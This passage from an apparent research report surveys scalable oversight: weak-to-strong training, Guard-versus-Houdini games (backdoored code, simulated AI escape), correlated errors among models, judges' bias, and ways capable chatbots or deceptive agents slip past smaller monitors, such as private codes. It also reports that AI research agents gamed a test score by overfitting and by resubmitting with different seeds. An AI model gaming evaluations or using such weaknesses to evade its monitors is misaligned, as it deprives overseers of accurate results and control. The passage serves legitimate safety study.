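### Later weak-to-strong results

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a 0.5-billion-parameter model to label chat preferences for a 4-billion-parameter student. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working as research agents for a combined 800 hours, reached 0.97. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method also achieved a PGR of 0.94 on checking maths and 0.47 on checking code.

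One of the agents' methods curated the data by scoring each example on how well its weak label fitted the strong model's embeddings, for instance by whether similar examples had the same label. Training on the best-scoring half gave a PGR of 0.75. *DC-W2S* (2026) also selects the more valuable weak labels, but for reward models that score steps of biological reasoning. Curation can therefore help a developer whose only labeller is weak, though it relies here on the strong model to find the better labels.

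The 0.97 figure is probably too high. The agents could submit unlimited sets of predictions and saw the test score each time, so they could fit their methods to the test. Some also cheated, for example by resubmitting with different random seeds and keeping the best result. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it gained half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect that they extracted the model's own preferences too crudely and that the method may still work.

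A student can also look successful on data like its training data and fail elsewhere. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on labels from models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, then tested them on other preference datasets for the same broad quality. One student beat its teacher by 1.48 points on the harmlessness data it was trained on, but by only 0.52 points on another harmlessness dataset. Keeping the student's activations close to those of the original pre-trained model improved transfer in many cases, but one student trained this way still scored 2.6 points below its teacher on an unfamiliar dataset.

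The same experiments show that PGR can be misleading. One student had a PGR of 1,537.5%, yet its net transfer to another dataset was slightly negative. PGR divides by the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling, so it becomes very large when the two are almost equal. A gain of 1.23 points and a gap of 0.08 points would produce a PGR of 1,537.5%.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's error and traces the main limits to the quality of the weak supervisor and the training objective. A developer therefore can't count on the student to make up for a poor supervisor.

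### Oversight as a game between unequal players

In weak-to-strong training the small model only supplies labels. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had the weaker model do the overseeing itself. They treated oversight as a game between a "Guard", which tries to catch or stop bad behaviour, and a "Houdini", which tries to get away with it. Each model received a rating in each role, using the Elo system from chess:

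$$P(\text{Guard wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

E_H and E_G are the two players' ratings in that game. The Guard wins half the time when the ratings are equal, and 1 game in 11 when its rating is 400 points lower.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. They expected models below some level of general ability to be unable to play the game at all. Above that level, they expected skill to rise linearly with general ability and eventually level off, as it does in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw.

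The table shows how skill in four games changed with general ability, and the predicted rate of successful oversight when the overseen model is 400 points ahead in general ability.

| Game | Guard's job | Guard's skill | Houdini's skill | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among six players | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
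| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault planted in a program | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

The result for Debate is less impressive than it looks because a judge who guesses is right half the time, whereas a random player almost never wins the other games.

These rates are extrapolated from 14 models that span only 274 points of general ability, and the calculation assumes that the straight lines continue without levelling off. Engels and colleagues also told the Houdinis to misbehave, so the games don't show how a model that had learned during training to deceive would act.

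Another assumption matters more for claim 4. The rates allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. In an invented game, a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill to either role. Against a Houdini 400 points more capable, the Guard has no advantage and wins 50% of the time. Adding one model halfway between them gives the Guard a 200-point advantage at each step, so it has a 76% chance of winning each step and a 58% chance of winning both. If the Guard has no advantage over a Houdini of equal ability, the extra step lowers its overall chance from 9% to 6%.

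The rates in the table use whichever number of steps works best, so a small overseer acting alone can do no better than these rates and would do worse in some games. When nested oversight helps, it does so by using a larger overseer at each step.

Even so, not all four games give evidence against using a small overseer. In Debate, more capable debaters were no better at misleading the judge, so a fixed judge would do about as well against them as against weaker debaters. In Backdoor Code, more capable models planted more working faults, but these were no harder to spot. The overseer's low success rate in that game comes largely from the rising number of working faults. Engels and colleagues note that the faults only had to get past automated tests and that many were obvious to people, so real sabotage could be much harder to find.

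### Errors that models share

An overseer also has to be right where the model it oversees is wrong. Suppose a model and its overseer each get 10% of questions wrong, and the overseer approves any answer that matches its own. If their errors are independent, at most 1% of all answers are wrong and approved. If the overseer makes the same mistake on half of the questions that the model gets wrong, 5% of all answers are wrong and approved.

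Errors are substantially correlated across language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. In a larger set of 349 models, errors were more alike between models with the same developer, the same architecture or a similar size. They were also more alike between more accurate models, even after controlling for those factors.

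Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models. When they compared models of similar ability from different developers, the more capable models made more similar mistakes. Their measure of similarity has the same form as Cohen's kappa but calculates chance agreement from the two models' accuracies, because accurate models often agree just by being right.

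Models used as judges also gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model judged that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had answered 71% of questions correctly and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model 67%. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Goel and colleagues found this bias across nine judges, even after controlling for accuracy.

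Goel and colleagues found that in weak-to-strong training, student models gained less from supervisors whose errors resembled their own. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after they controlled for the difference in accuracy between the two models. The results come from multiple-choice tests, and Goel and colleagues don't claim that similarity causes the smaller gains.

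A much smaller overseer might have the advantage of making different mistakes from the model it checks, but it also makes more of them. Kim and colleagues found that when a judge model grades against its own answers, it underrates models more accurate than itself, because it marks their correct answers wrong wherever its own are mistaken. A developer who trained a strong model on these grades would teach it the judge's errors.

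Using several overseers helps less when their errors are correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between those of human forecasters. By the formula used earlier for near-duplicate examples, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority vote did not always select the correct answer.

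None of these studies measured shared errors between safety classifiers and chatbots. The risk of such errors is probably greatest when the overseer has to work out the right answer itself, because the multiple-choice tests measure that ability.

### Recognizing harm and judging expert work

These results suggest that claim 4 may be true of some tasks and false of others. When harm is visible in the text, an overseer needs enough ability to recognize it, and additional ability may help little. When the overseer has to judge work it could not do itself, it needs to be more capable as the overseen model becomes more capable.

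The harm in a request for a nerve agent recipe is visible in the request itself, which is the same whichever chatbot receives it. A classifier can recognize such a request without having to determine whether a recipe would work. In the *WorldPM* experiment, the larger reward model's advantage on safety came almost entirely from harmless requests that look harmful. The classifier may therefore need fairly high ability, but that requirement need not keep rising as the chatbot becomes more capable.

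Checking answers to maths problems is one kind of expert work. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models solved problems and then judged one another's solutions without seeing the correct answers. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a newer and stronger model with less than half the judge's parameters. To make the comparison fair, the researchers used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once.

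Weaker models tended to contradict themselves or make other obvious errors. Stronger models more often made one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reasoned consistently from it. The resulting solution looks sound to a judge that hasn't noticed the missing case.

A better model can pass more errors to the user if its overseer catches a smaller share of them. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 problems wrong and its overseer catches 68% of the errors, so 32 reach the user. If its successor gets only 50 wrong but the overseer catches 17% of those errors, about 42 reach the user.

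Claim 4 fails on this task, but enlarging the overseer is only a partial remedy. On problems of medium difficulty, models that solved problems better also judged solutions better, with a correlation above 0.9. On hard maths problems, judging accuracy levelled off at about 65%, where guessing gives 50%. When the solutions came from strong models, GPT-4o was little more useful as a judge than a 7-billion-parameter model, and neither helped much. Zhou and colleagues used general-purpose models as judges without training them for the job, so training on curated examples of subtle errors might improve both small and large judges.

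Some expert work is easy to check. As Zhou and colleagues point out, finding the prime factors of a large number is difficult, but anyone can check the answer by multiplying them. An overseer may still fail at an easy check because nobody has told it what to look for. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine language models as monitors for a fault that appeared as a simple mismatch between types of data. They averaged 60.9%, compared with 50% for guessing, although a 20-line program could detect every case. Models told what to compare scored at least 99.7%. The study found no link between a monitor's ability and its shortfall, but with nine models it could have detected only a very strong one.

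A small overseer could therefore judge some expert work if someone first turned the judgment into simple checks. Whoever designs the checks has to know what can go wrong, which is harder when the overseen model knows more about the subject than its developers do.

### Harm that a small classifier cannot read

One objection to the division between visible harm and expert work is that a more capable chatbot can express otherwise recognizable harm in forms that a small classifier can't read. For example, a user could ask for dangerous instructions in a private code. A weak chatbot would lose track of the code after a few lines, while a strong one might follow it for pages. A classifier that could recognize the same instructions in plain English would detect only harmless words. Users can also have a capable model write the request, so progress in chatbots can make even prompt moderation harder.

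A direct test would keep one small classifier fixed and have chatbots of increasing ability disguise the same harmful content. The closest evidence comes from deception by AI agents. *FormalJudge* (2026) tested language models as judges on 200 deceptive and 200 honest records for each size of agent. Every judge became less accurate as agent size increased, and the smaller judges did notably worse than the larger ones. Larger agents produced more convincing fake files and more coherent false reasoning. This supports the objection, although detecting whether an agent is lying is harder than recognizing a dangerous recipe.

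The same experiments tested a way to keep the overseer small. The language model extracted only simple facts from the record, and a logic program combined them into a verdict. This method's advantage over the best ordinary judge grew as the agent got larger. It works when people can state in advance which facts would prove deception, but a private code could hide those facts too.

A developer can also block text that the classifier can't read, since detecting that text is disguised may require much less ability than decoding it. This fails if the disguised text looks like ordinary prose, and it would block some legitimate use of computer code, rare languages and technical notation. Another option is a probe, which uses the chatbot's internal representation of what it is writing. If neither works, the developer needs an overseer that can decode whatever the chatbot can encode, and that overseer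 would have to grow as the chatbot does.
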